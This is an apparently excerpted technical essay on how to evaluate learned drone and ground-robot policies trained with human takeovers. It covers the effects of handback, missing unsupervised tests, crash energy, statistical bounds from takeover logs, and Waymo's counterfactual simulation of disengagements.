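The normal test also has a blind spot, because a flight without an operator has no handbacks. Conrad and colleagues studied what happens after a handback by simulating a drone that crosses a 20-metre square at 1.5 metres per second among ten other moving aircraft. The policy receives noisy updates on at most the three nearest aircraft every 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and it receives no information about its destination for four seconds at a time. It needs memory to handle these gaps, and a policy without memory succeeded in only about 10% of flights, even with just three other aircraft.

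To isolate the effect of an override, Conrad and colleagues flew every situation twice, with the same starting positions and random seed. In one flight the policy had control throughout. In the other, a scripted supervisor took over for one or two seconds and then gave control back. They flew 500 pairs for each setting.

The supervisors ranged from helpful to hostile. One avoided other aircraft using the same information as the policy, while another planned with perfect knowledge of the surrounding aircraft. A very cautious one turned away from the nearest aircraft, and a hostile one steered towards it. The last held its heading, as a drone might after losing its radio link. The policies had not trained with this supervisor.

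With an ordinary recurrent policy (one that carries a memory forward from step to step), the interrupted drone later collided in 15% of pairs in which the uninterrupted drone did not. In 23% of pairs, the override turned a successful flight into a failure. The policy had trained with random overrides, but that alone was not enough to prevent these failures.

Those rates count the flights that an override spoiled but don't subtract any that it saved, and even a harmless detour changes which aircraft the drone meets later. They also leave out every pair with a collision during the override or within 1.5 seconds of handback. Conrad and colleagues excluded these to avoid blaming the policy when the supervisor handed back a hopeless situation. That makes sense for studying memory, but an operator deciding when to hand back control would most want to know about those collisions.

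Part of the rise in collisions comes from the override leaving the drone in a different place. To separate this from the effect on memory, Conrad and colleagues copied the interrupted policy's memory at handback into the matching uninterrupted drone, leaving that drone's position and current view unchanged. Collisions rose by 4.6%. If that means percentage points, memory alone would account for about a third of the 15%, though these tests used slightly different override times, so the comparison is rough.

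The disturbance can also sustain itself. When Conrad and colleagues fed both policies identical observations after handback, the difference between their memories faded much faster than it did in free flight. In free flight, a disturbed memory changes the next command, which moves the drone to a different place, where the policy receives different observations and stores those too.

A single long override did more harm than several short ones with the same total time. One two-second override turned 48% of flights from success to failure, compared with about 30% for four half-second overrides. Even three one-second overrides, which last longer in total, did so in only about 35% of flights. Holding on until everything looks calm, as operators naturally want to do, may therefore do harm, at least with this kind of policy.

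Wiping the memory at handback increased collisions because it also erased useful information about traffic and the destination. Ignoring the drone's observations during the override didn't reliably help. Giving the policy two more inputs did help. One was a flag showing whether the last command had been overridden, and the other was the command that the policy itself had proposed. Conrad and colleagues tried three ways of building these inputs into the network. Collisions after handback fell from 15% to between 4% and 6%, a reduction of 74% for the best design, and spoiled flights fell from 23% to between 7% and 14%. Performance without interruptions did not get worse.

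The new designs' advantage was less consistent when the supervisor reacted to danger instead of following a schedule. In one such test, the supervisor always took over when another aircraft came within two metres and gave control back once all were at least three metres away. The network that kept a separate memory for overrides failed on about 47% of otherwise successful flights, little better than the ordinary policy, while the best of the three new designs failed on about 24%. Conrad and colleagues also had one person intervene once per flight, for 40 flights with each design. The new designs again did better, failing on 21% to 25% of otherwise successful flights compared with about 65% for the ordinary policy, though one operator can't represent operators in general.

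Robots other than drones can also have trouble after a takeover. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at takeover made the fingers jump and left the robot performing worse afterward.

### Would the 2018 drone have this problem?

The 2018 system would probably have a milder form of this problem. Its policy's input covers only the last 2.5 seconds of flight, so the override soon drops out of it, whereas Conrad's policy carries its memory through the whole flight. The 2018 frames also contain what the drone sensed, such as depth images and speeds, but not the commands it executed. Immediately after handback, they show a real approach to an obstacle that the operator flew.

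The tasks also differ. Conrad and colleagues consider handback irrelevant to short-range collision avoidance, where the drone can compute a new manoeuvre from what it currently senses. The 2018 drone spends most of its time avoiding stationary obstacles at short range.

Yet its policy does use past frames. Wang and colleagues trained three kinds of network to predict the simulated operator's commands. The network given a single frame had an average squared error above 0.02, compared with 0.0044 for the recurrent network they adopted. They also credit the use of several frames for the drone's escape from the blind alley. Frames left over from an override could therefore affect the policy's commands for those 2.5 seconds, and the altered flight path could still affect them afterwards.

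Conrad's collision figures provide little evidence on this, because they exclude the first 1.5 seconds after handback and cover only the last second of the 2018 policy's window. Flying the 2018 policy in matched pairs and counting the early crashes would provide that evidence, and would take little work in the existing simulator. A team would need to run both this test and the normal one, since a policy can be safe alone but unsafe in the seconds after a rescue, or the other way round.

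### What the simulators leave out

The 2018 simulator supplied the drone's speed and position directly, while the real drone had to estimate them from camera images. The real drone's depth images were also much noisier, and processing delayed its decisions by as much as 0.3 or 0.4 seconds, or three to four of the policy's steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise and delay explain why the real drone did not match the simulated one. During a 0.4-second delay, a drone flying at 0.2 metres per second travels 8 centimetres, which a cautious policy can absorb, but one flying at 10 metres per second travels 4 metres.

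Goecks and colleagues say outdoor flight will differ from the simulation because of gusts, cameras that handle bright and dark areas poorly, and vehicle behaviour that the simulator doesn't model. They expect the operator to correct for these differences, and that may well work. But each correction changes the policy, so the 90% success rate would no longer describe the policy that is flying. Moving to hardware has also taken time. Goecks's dissertation, *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), includes the landing experiment and still validated the approach for drones in simulation.

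The operator is harder to simulate accurately. Wang's simulated operator made mistakes at the same rate on the last flight as on the first. It had the exact position of every obstacle and checked the drone at every step. The simulation left out the boredom of watching a drone that rarely goes wrong and the mistake of reaching for the wrong stick.

It also decided when to step in from the present moment alone, which real people don't seem to do. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm over 24 training runs. The quality of the arm's latest action was almost the same whether or not a person was about to intervene, but before interventions, progress had stalled or gone backwards over the preceding steps. The corrections were also often poor, and worse than demonstrations of the same kind of task from the start.

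A stalled robot arm is harmless, so its supervisor can wait, while a drone's operator is mostly watching for a crash. Stalling may therefore matter less in flight. But a drone's operator may well watch an approach develop for a second or two before acting, and Wang's classifier can't reproduce that behavior.

This affects which training method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by how well they did with real people, then repeated the ranking with three simulated operators. The simulated operator that reacted to stalled progress reproduced the human ranking exactly. The rankings from the other two, which reacted to bad individual actions or stepped in at random, matched it less well. Luo's method, which learns from the decision to intervene, had done well with simulated experts but failed to learn its tasks with real people within the practice allowed. The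 study is small, and the researchers were promoting a competing algorithm and had tuned their simulated operator on human data. Even so, the order of the five methods in the 2018 comparison could change with a different operator. This doubt applies less to the 42% figure, because one plausible operator is enough to show that a policy can look acceptable under supervision and crash without it.

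## Real flights: what was tested, and why not without the operator

After their simulations, Wang and colleagues trained the policy on a real drone while a person stood by with the remote controller. They measured how much that person had to fly, but they never let the policy fly with the override removed. Other researchers have let real robots run until they hit something. These experiments differ mostly in what a crash would break and who might be standing nearby, and much less in how the robot learns.

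### The 2018 flights

The drone was a 1.6 kg quadrotor measuring 38 cm. It carried a stereo camera, ultrasonic sensors facing left, right and forward, and a small Nvidia computer that did all the processing on board. The obstacles were triangular and square pillars of foam board.

The policy controlled only the drone's tilt, choosing ten times a second how far to tilt it forward or back and left or right. Two other controllers held the height and heading, and a faster one, running 400 times a second, turned the combined commands into motor speeds. When the operator turned on a switch, commands from the remote controller replaced the combined commands, and the faster controller continued to stabilise the drone.

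The policy could command at most 0.1 radian of tilt, about 5.7 degrees, along either axis. At that angle a quadrotor accelerates at roughly 1 metre per second squared (gravity multiplied by the tilt), so a command for full tilt towards a pillar would take a second to add 1 metre per second. The operator needed that margin because matching the two camera images and estimating the drone's motion delayed its decisions by as much as 0.3 or 0.4 seconds, and a full-tilt mistake adds at most 0.4 metres per second in that time. The limit also restricts the policy's braking, so it needs about half a metre to stop the drone from 1 metre per second.

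Before training the real drone with overrides, Wang and colleagues took the networks they had trained in simulation and adjusted the policy to fit 100,000 frames of expert flying, recorded in various cluttered scenes (nearly three hours at ten frames a second). They say they did this to keep the cost of the real experiment acceptable. In each round of training with overrides, the drone flew 5,000 frames, or about 20 passes through the obstacles, which took a little over eight minutes at about 25 seconds a pass. The algorithm went through the new data 20 times each round. Every few passes, the team moved the pillars at random.

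After every 20,000 frames, the researchers ran the intervention-aided test in two scenes they had built for testing. The intervention rate and the time the operator spent in control fell substantially as training went on, though the real drone did not do as well as the simulated one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method "ensures safety in the training process". They do not report how often the real drone crashed or nearly crashed, or how many people served as operator. The conclusion may well be true, but readers can't check it, and even the simulated operator in the same paper didn't prevent every collision. If the same person supervised every real flight, some of the fall in the intervention rate could have come from that person getting to know the drone and the two test scenes, and perhaps growing more willing to let the policy carry on.

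### The missing test

Wang and colleagues explain in half a sentence that they left out the normal test because it was "not available in reality due to the safety issue". They don't say what could have gone wrong or who might have been hurt. Elsewhere in the paper, they use nearly the same words to explain why they compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning only in simulation. This looks more like a general rule against letting a learning drone crash than a response to a hazard in this particular room, but that is an interpretation.

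The danger and the number of flights required may explain why the policy wasn't tested without the operator. One failure can wreck the aircraft, together with its computer and cameras, and its propellers can injure someone. A useful test also takes many flights. A policy that crashes once in ten flights would crash twice, on average, in a test of 20 passes, and would still have a 12% chance of completing all 20 without a crash. Plotting how a policy improves requires testing it at intervals, including early on, when it is at its worst. Ten tests of 20 passes each would mean 200 flights without an override, many of them with a policy known to be unfinished.

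These are good reasons not to run the normal test every 20,000 frames, but much weaker reasons not to run it once with the finished policy. Twenty passes would have taken about eight minutes of flying. The pillars were foam, the tilt limit ruled out violent manoeuvres, and a net could have kept people away from the propellers. The main remaining reason not to run the test was the cost of repairs.

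So "not available" means the team decided that the information was not worth the risk of damage. That may have been right if they had only one aircraft or a close deadline, but the information would have been very valuable. The simulated normal test used a different policy in easier conditions, and it had already shown Wang and colleagues how badly a policy that does acceptably with an operator can fly alone.

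Treating the omission as a decision rather than an impossibility is also more useful to anyone planning a similar experiment, because they can change the aircraft, the obstacles or the room until the risk is acceptable.

### A tethered drone in the forest

Ross and colleagues had flown a learned policy among real trees several years earlier, with a much cheaper aircraft, a 420-gram Parrot AR.Drone. They began indoors among plastic trees, flying at 0.35 metres per second through 11 fixed arrangements of obstacles, and counted the arrangements in which the pilot had to intervene. After three rounds of training, the policy flew all 11 without intervention, though it had also trained on the same arrangements.

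Outdoors, a light tether restrained the drone during both training and testing. It flew at about 1 metre per second in a park with roughly one tree in every 12-metre square. A newer model with a better camera then flew at 1.5 metres per second in thick forest with a tree in every 3-metre square. Ross and colleagues found that the drone flew on its own for an average of about 50 metres before a failure in the park and 40 metres in the forest. They tested the final policies over 800 metres in the park and 400 metres in the forest, which implies roughly 16 and 10 failures.

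Some of these failures were crashes. Ross and colleagues describe the drone turning away from one tree and hitting another that was outside its camera's narrow field of view. Other flights ended because the pilot forced a landing to prevent a crash, and their results don't separate these flights from the crashes. A forced landing ends a flight before the drone would have crashed, and sometimes it would not have crashed at all. The average distance to an actual collision was therefore probably longer than 40 or 50 metres, by an unknown amount.

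Leaving out failures caused by the narrow camera view, branches and leaves raises the drone's average distance to about 120 metres in both places. This is a sensible way to work out what to improve next, but it doesn't measure how safe the drone was, because hitting a branch is still a collision. With every kind of obstacle counted, the human pilot averaged about 80 metres in the forest, twice the drone's distance. This suggests that the forest was difficult to fly through.

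The pilot's rescues also left gaps in the training data. DAgger needs the pilot's labels for every situation the policy reaches, including the moments just before a crash. When the pilot ends the flight early, those moments never enter the data. Ross and colleagues argue that the algorithm's guarantees still hold as long as it can learn a policy that stays inside the region where the pilot lets it fly. That condition is reasonable indoors but harder to meet in a forest, where a gust or an unseen branch can push the drone out of that region.

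### An orchard with a blind pilot

Wei and colleagues kept the pilot in every test and defined a failure as a human intervention. Their drone was over four times as heavy as the forest drone. It flew gently, at 0.6 metres per second with the pilot correcting only the turns, but hitting a branch or the ground could still have damaged it.

They compared the controllers more carefully than the 2018 study did. They trained three controllers, flew them in random order, and did not tell the pilot which one was flying. This matters because a pilot who expects the new design to do well may wait an extra second before stepping in, which lowers its intervention rate. After three rounds, the new controller's average intervention rate was below 10%, lower than either of the other two.

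The blinding was a good idea, but it can't have been complete, since a pilot who watches three controllers for long enough may start to recognise them by how they fly. The results are also less decisive than they sound, because Wei and colleagues called a difference significant if the chance of seeing one that large by luck was under 10%, rather than the more usual 5%. Against one of the rival controllers, the figure in the last round was 7.5%. One pilot supplied all the interventions in this comparison.

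Not telling the pilot which controller was flying also doesn't account for changes in the pilot between rounds, and Wei and colleagues noticed one. As the policy improved, the pilot found it harder to judge whether the drone was about to hit something and tended to wait until it was close to crashing before correcting it. These late corrections were inconsistent, and retraining on them could make the policy worse, so the team stopped after three rounds.

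The pilot's corrections supplied 5,193 training samples after the first round, 2,507 after the second and 630 after the third. A better policy needs fewer corrections, and the recorded flights do show that the policy improved. But a pilot who waits longer before correcting also records fewer corrections, and these figures don't distinguish the two causes. A normal test, in which the drone flies unsupervised, would distinguish them because the pilot's patience couldn't affect how often it crashes.

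The need for a pilot also limited how fast the drone could be tested. Wei and colleagues tested their controllers at 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second, with four flights at each speed, and stopped there because at higher speeds the pilot would not have had time to recover the drone. That was a responsible choice, but a team that relies on an operator can only test a policy at speeds where the operator can still help. If the finished drone is meant to fly faster, the supervised tests don't cover its highest-stakes flights.

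Some interventions in the orchard had little to do with danger. The policy became unreliable near the end of a row, where few trees were left to steer by, and the pilot had to switch to manual control after the last pair. Where trees were missing on one side, the pilot had to point the drone back down the row. These are real weaknesses of the policy, but a count of interventions treats them the same as a drone heading for a branch.

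Other flights gave only qualitative results. In a walnut orchard it had never visited, the drone flew the length of a row, around 150 metres, without help. In a narrower almond row with denser foliage, it got past one protruding branch but needed the pilot to intervene at another.

### Robots tested on the ground

Peng and colleagues could count collisions directly because their robots stayed on the ground and could not fall from a height. They trained a wheeled delivery robot in a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, with about seven minutes of human supervision, and then ran 20 trials of each of four tasks. A trial counted as a failure if the robot hit anything or got stuck. For comparison, they trained a second policy to imitate the same amount of human demonstration.

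| Task | Success after training with interventions | Success after copying demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Driving down an empty corridor | 100% | 25% |
| Passing stationary obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Passing a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 100% | 60% |

Twenty trials are too few to tell an 85% success rate from 90%, a difference of one success (17 versus 18). They are plenty for the first row, where one policy succeeded 20 times and the other 5. The trials also produced a count of actual failures, which, unlike an intervention rate, doesn't depend on how nervous the operator is.

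In one of the trials, the copying policy drove into a person standing in its path. Peng and colleagues don't mention whether anyone could stop the robot during testing. Someone probably could, but this matters less than it would for a drone, because stopping a wheeled robot leaves it upright and undamaged, and the tester can record the trial as a failure.

A further experiment, in an empty car park, shows that supervision can hide successes as well as crashes. A four-legged robot had to follow a person who walked off at a right angle, a movement that never occurred in training. The policy trained with interventions managed it in all 20 trials, and the copying policy in none. The person could leave the camera's view, and the robot then had to work out from the preceding second which way to turn. An operator standing by might well have taken over as soon as the person disappeared, and the log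 would then have recorded an intervention instead of a recovery.

### A drone built to be crashed

A flying robot can be given the same kind of test if crashing it costs almost nothing. Gandhi and colleagues used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 inside a protective hull that let it bump into things without damaging the rotors. The drone took off, chose a random direction and flew straight until its accelerometer registered a collision. It then used its cameras to return to its starting point and chose another direction. It repeated this until a collision left it unable to recover. Gandhi and colleagues recorded 11,500 collisions in about 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments, or one every 12 or 13 seconds. Because the hulls were cheap and easy to replace, they describe the cost of a catastrophic failure as "negligible".

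The researchers considered having a person steer the drone into things but decided against it, because a person's intuition would have biased the choice of collisions. They used pictures from each approach to train a network to distinguish between the early ones, when flying straight ahead was fine, and the last ones before impact, when it wasn't. The trained network then flew the drone, which crashed only where the network was wrong. Those crashes gave the researchers more examples of the network's particular mistakes, examples that are lost when an operator overrides the drone before impact.

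Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone in the normal way, flying it five times in each of six places and measuring how far it went before a collision. They gave human pilots the same task, with a joystick and only the drone's camera picture to guide them.

| Place | Learned policy, average metres before collision | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (also used in training) | 54.0 | 99.9 |
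| Entrance hall (also used in training) | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Short corridors with right-angle turns | 22.4 | 70.6 |
| Straight hallway | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| The same hallway with chairs | 86.9 | 69.3 |

The policy did better than the humans in the two hallways and clearly worse in the other four places, including both places where it had trained. Each place had only five flights, and a drone that hits something every 50 metres is unusable without its hull. But the comparison would make no sense in an intervention-aided test, because the person would be both competing with the drone and judging when it had failed.

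### What makes a crash affordable

A drone that hits an obstacle can do damage through the impact and through any fall that follows. The energy of the impact is at most ½mv², where m is the mass and v the speed. The energy of the fall is mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h the height. The table applies these formulas to the experiments above. It uses the simulator's ideal speed for the 2018 drone, because the real drone's speed is not reported, and the slower of the two outdoor speeds for the forest drone.

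| Drone | Mass | Speed | Impact energy | Energy for each metre fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, park | 0.42 kg | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 joules | 4 joules |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.6 kg | 0.2 m/s | 0.03 joules | 16 joules |
| Wei and colleagues | 1.8 kg | 0.6 m/s | 0.3 joules | 18 joules |

At these speeds, the fall matters far more than the collision. If the orchard drone dropped from head height, about 1.8 metres, it would hit the ground at about 6 metres per second, ten times its flying speed. Flying low over a soft floor would therefore protect the drone more than flying slowly. Collisions matter more as drones get faster, because impact energy grows with the square of the speed. At 10 metres per second, the orchard drone would hit a tree with 90 joules.

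Both energies are proportional to mass, which is why many of the boldest tests use very small drones. But a light drone can't carry much. The forest drone sent its camera pictures over Wi-Fi to a separate computer, which sent steering commands back. That added a delay, and one successful test flight ended after 100 metres because the drone had reached the limit of its radio range. The 2018 drone did all its computing on board and weighed nearly four times as much.

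Nets mainly protect people. A drone inside a net can still hit a pillar and break, but it can't reach anyone outside, so the team only has to decide how much it will spend on repairs. The operator also no longer has to judge whether the drone will miss the next pillar. He needs the switch only for events the team has listed beforehand, such as a fire or a person stepping inside the net. A flight under those rules is effectively a normal test, because the operator doesn't step in to prevent the policy's mistakes.

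A tether can do some of this outdoors, where a net may be impractical. It keeps a drone from flying away, and one attached from above can catch it when it falls, but the drone can still hit a tree within reach. The tether can also snag, and it pulls on the drone, so the drone handles slightly differently than it will in free flight.

Soft obstacles have a similar drawback. Foam pillars make crashes less damaging, but they are also thick, stationary and easy to see. In the park where Ross and colleagues flew, nearly a third of the failures involved obstacles such as branches and leaves, which their camera barely picked up. Passing a normal test among foam pillars would have shown only that a policy could avoid pillars. That would still have been useful to know in 2018, when the drone only had to avoid pillars, but it would not have justified sending the drone into an orchard.

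Engineers can also soften the drone. *HoLoArm* is one recent example, a quadrotor with flexible arms that is meant to tolerate collisions (*HoLoArm*, 2026).

The soft drone's structure makes its motion hard to model, and flight policies don't move easily between aircraft. Wei and colleagues say their policy could not be used directly on a drone of a different size or weight. A good result on a soft drone is therefore only indirect evidence about a rigid one.

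A soft frame doesn't remove the need for a net, because a drone that survives a collision undamaged could still fly off in the wrong direction. *REFLEX* (2026), which is about collision recovery for soft quadrotors, points out that faster collisions corrupt the drone's estimates of its position and velocity. Several learned controllers that run directly on flight hardware depend on those estimates. The *REFLEX* policy avoids the problem by stabilising the drone without using either estimate.

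Another approach is to remove the object that the drone might hit. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real quadcopter chased an opponent simulated on a ground computer, in an indoor arena measuring 8 by 8 by 5 metres. The researchers chose this arrangement for safety and identified catches and collisions afterwards from the flight logs. A team could test obstacle avoidance in the same way, with real motors and delays but simulated pillars. This is easy if the policy receives obstacle positions as numbers. The 2018 policy used depth images, so its team would have had to generate artificial ones. Those would have lacked the noise of real images, which was one of the main things that needed testing.

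All these arrangements work best with a policy that has stopped learning. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) argues for continuing to learn in real flight, because worn parts, a draining battery and complicated airflow make the aircraft differ from any model used to train it. It names safety and the shortage of data as the two main difficulties. If a drone keeps learning, the team has to decide how much the policy can change before they repeat the normal test. The paper also describes an alternative: engineers use real flights to correct the simulator, then retrain the policy offline. The deployed policy stays fixed, so they can finish a normal test on it before anyone relies on the drone.

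## What supervised flight records can say about unsupervised flight

A team that never removes the override can still study the log of its supervised flights. The log records crashes and takeovers, but not how each interrupted flight would have ended if the operator had not taken over.

Let p be the share of flights that crash with no takeover, q the share in which the operator takes over, and c the chance that a taken-over flight would have crashed if left alone. Then

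unsupervised crash rate = p + q × c.

Counting flights gives p and q but not c, because once the operator takes over, no one can observe whether the policy would have crashed. If a team makes 100 flights, with one crash and 20 takeovers, the policy alone would have crashed in 1% of flights if none of the takeovers was necessary, and in 21% if all of them were. The counts are equally consistent with any figure in between.

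The formula assumes that the unsupervised flights will take place in the same conditions, and that the operator affects a flight only by taking over. A flight with several takeovers counts once, because after the first takeover the drone is somewhere it might never have reached alone, so later takeovers reveal little about how it would have flown unsupervised. A takeover that ends in a crash also belongs in q, because the policy might have avoided the crash.

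The upper end of the range, p + q, is the share of flights with a crash or a takeover. In the same conditions, the policy's own crash rate can't be higher than p + q. That limit holds whether the operator is nervous or careless, because if a careless operator misses a danger and the drone crashes, the flight still counts. Treating every takeover as a failure, as Wei and colleagues did, is therefore cautious rather than arbitrary. If takeovers stop, q is 0, c no longer matters, and a supervised flight is as informative as a normal test.

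### Fewer takeovers with the same policy

Suppose that, in every 100 flights without supervision, a policy would crash in 10 and come very close to an obstacle without hitting it in another 10. A new operator takes over in all 20, so p is 0, q is 20% and c is 50%. A month later, the same operator trusts the drone more and takes over in only 10 of 100 flights. Nine of those takeovers prevent a crash and one is unnecessary, but the operator fails to prevent one other crash. Now p is 1%, q is 10% and c is 90%.

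Takeovers halved from the first month to the second, but the unsupervised crash rate stayed at 10%. A tired operator can produce the same pattern, though probably with more crashes during supervised flight.

Easier scenes also reduce takeovers. Wei and colleagues gathered their first demonstrations in late summer and autumn and ran the later training rounds in autumn and winter, when orchard trees lose their leaves. When they flew in spring, the denser foliage often forced the drone into sharp turns. Thinner foliage could explain some of the fall in takeovers from round to round, but not why one controller did better than another in the same round.

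A team can check for both problems by keeping a frozen copy of an early policy and mixing it into later sessions without telling the operator. If the operator also takes over from the frozen copy less often than before, the operator or the scenes have changed. This takes some flying time and keeps the worse policy in use for longer, but it needs no new equipment.

### What to count

Researchers summarise takeovers in several ways, and the choice affects what a reader can work out about q.

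| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of time under operator control | A slow return to safety counts for more than a quick rescue from a near-crash |
| Takeovers per hour or per kilometre | An operator who lets go too early and grabs the controls again counts twice, and easy distance dilutes the rate |
| Distance to the first takeover | A short course limits the distance, and an average hides where the trouble occurs |
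| Share of flights with a takeover or a crash | Longer flights raise it, so it only applies to flights of similar length |

The share of time under operator control is the least useful measure for estimating crashes. An intervention rate of 1% in flights of 600 steps means the operator flies an average of six steps per flight. That could be six steps in every flight, which makes q 100%, or 60 steps in one flight out of ten, which makes q 10%. If no flight crashed, the unsupervised crash rate could be anything up to 100% in the first case but no more than 10% in the second. Wang and colleagues reported a rate below 1% for their best simulated policy, but that rate alone doesn't provide a useful limit on crashes. Reporting how many flights had a takeover would have provided one with almost no extra work.

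Distance to the first takeover is better because it ignores everything after that takeover, but it is easy to misread. If the risk of a takeover is the same at every metre and the average distance to the first one is d, the chance of flying L metres without a takeover is e^(−L/d). A drone that averages 150 metres would then complete a 150-metre row without a takeover only 37% of the time. The average must also account for flights that reach the end of the row without a takeover. Simply averaging the recorded distances makes good policies look worse than they are, particularly in short rows.

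### How many flights are enough

Even a perfect record has a statistical limit. If a policy crashes with probability r, the chance of n independent flights with no crash is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a drone completes 50 independent flights without a collision, we can be 95% confident only that its collision rate is below about 6% per flight.

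The zero that Wang and colleagues reported in simulation is weaker evidence than that, because the drone flew the same ten scenes five times. If the five flights in a scene always turned out the same way, there would be only ten independent results, and the limit would be 26%. The true limit is somewhere between that and the limit for 50 independent flights. A standard correction divides the number of flights by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flights per scene and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 5 and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 flights count as about 17 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 16%. The five evaluations also came at successive stages of training, so they tested five slightly different policies.

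Flying once in each of 50 different scenes would have been better than flying five times in each of ten. This takes almost no extra work in a simulator that generates scenes at random, but on a real course someone has to move the pillars between flights.

A team needs 299 flights without a crash to show that the crash rate is below 1%. That is about two hours of flying at 25 seconds a pass, as on Wang's real course. If one flight crashes, the total needed rises to 473. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes almost 3,000 flights without a crash, or 21 hours. The same calculation works for supervised flights if the team counts takeovers as crashes. In the example of 100 flights with 21 crashes or takeovers, allowing for chance raises the upper end of the range from 21% to about 29%.

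These limits are valid only if the team chose the number of flights beforehand. A team might instead fly sets of 20 flights, making a small change after each set with a crash, until it gets a clean set with none. If the policy crashes in 10% of flights and none of the changes helps, the team has a 48% chance of getting a clean set within five attempts. It should report every set, or treat the clean one as a reason to run a new test with the number of flights fixed in advance.

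### Simulating the rest of the flight

One way to estimate c is to simulate what the policy would have done after each takeover. The robotaxi company Waymo did this for takeovers during 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*).

For each takeover, they started a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration, fed it the recorded sensor data, and ran the software version that had been driving at the time. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. An overlap didn't necessarily mean a crash, since a driver behind would have braked if the Waymo car had. When they found an overlap, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake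 and swerve to avoid a collision, and checked again.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so c was below 0.1%. But there were so many takeovers that simulated contacts still outnumbered actual ones, 29 to 18. One of the actual contacts came from a further 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Of the eight events severe enough to set off an airbag, five were simulated.

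| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collision | 14 | 2 |
| Collision at an angle, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on collision | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the car | 1 | 1 |

The operators also changed which kinds of accident appeared in the record. They could do little about a driver who hit them from behind, so most of the rear-end collisions actually happened, but they prevented most of the others. In four cases, another vehicle tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right. The operator took over each time, so this weakness appeared only in the simulations, where the car turned and the two vehicles collided.

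Schwall and colleagues call their simulations informative but not definitive, which seems right. The head-on collision, for example, depended on one assumption. A car was coming the wrong way down Waymo's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour, because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. Their models also produced a single response to each situation, whereas a range of reaction times would have given a probability. Another limitation is that Waymo built both the car and the models of other road users.

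The driverless miles provide a small check on the simulations. The whole study had one actual or simulated contact per 130,000 miles, which predicts about half a contact in the 65,000 driverless miles. One contact occurred, which is consistent with the simulations but would also be consistent with a much higher or lower underlying rate. Waymo also chose the end of the driverless period to include this collision.

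A drone team could borrow the method and skip the second stage, because pillars and trees don't react to the drone. Wei and colleagues already turned their flight recordings into three-dimensional maps of the orchard rows, though only to display the drone's path. The team could use such a map to check whether the path the policy would have taken runs through a branch.

It is hard to work out the path the drone would have flown without the takeover. A policy that steers by camera needs images from the simulated drone's position, but the log contains images from the operator's path. The team would have to generate the missing images from the map, which is most likely to omit thin branches. The log also doesn't record gusts directly. The resulting errors in the simulated path may be small for a second or two after the takeover, which is often long enough to tell whether the drone would have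 hit the obstacle that worried the operator. The simulation won't show whether the drone would have crashed somewhere else a minute later.

### Reweighting the flights that the operator left alone

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from data that a different policy produced. Here the mixed policy produced the data, and the team wants to evaluate the learned policy alone. The simplest version, which needs no simulator, discards flights with a takeover and gives extra weight to flights that reached similar situations but in which the operator happened not to take over.

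With G(s) again standing for the probability that the operator is in control in state s, a flight with no takeover gets the weight

w = 1/(1 − G(s_1)) × 1/(1 − G(s_2)) × …,

with one factor for each step. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the untouched flights that crashed, divided by the number of all flights.

Suppose 20 flights out of 100 reach a narrow gap, and the operator takes over there nine times out of ten. Two flights go through the gap without a takeover, and each has a weight of 10 because it represents ten flights that reached the gap. The gap then adds 0, 10 or 20 percentage points to the estimated crash rate, depending on whether neither, one or both of those two flights crash.

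If the operator always takes over at the gap, G is 1, the formula divides by zero, and there are no untouched flights to reweight. More supervised flying can't fix this, because the policy never acts in the states that matter most. Even modest takeover probabilities are a problem when they compound over many steps. If the operator has a 10% chance of taking over at each of 25 steps (2.5 seconds of flight at ten steps a second), only 7% of flights get through untouched, and each has a weight of about 14.

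The method also requires the log to contain everything that influences the operator. If the operator sees leaves moving and takes over whenever a gust is coming, the flights without a takeover are the calm ones, and giving them more weight makes the policy look safer than it is. Some versions fit a model that predicts crashes from the state and use it to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. That model can only extrapolate from states in which the policy was allowed to fly, which tend to be the safe ones.

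The team could instead have a computer ignore a random fifth of the operator's takeover requests. Each ignored request would then represent five, whatever the operator had seen, and the team could measure c directly. Ignoring requests is reckless in an orchard but reasonable inside a net with foam pillars, and it amounts to running the normal test on a sample of flights.

### California's disengagement reports

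Self-driving cars have a much longer public record of takeovers than drones do. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the state has required companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements" since 2014. A disengagement is a takeover by the safety driver because of a technical failure or some other concern.

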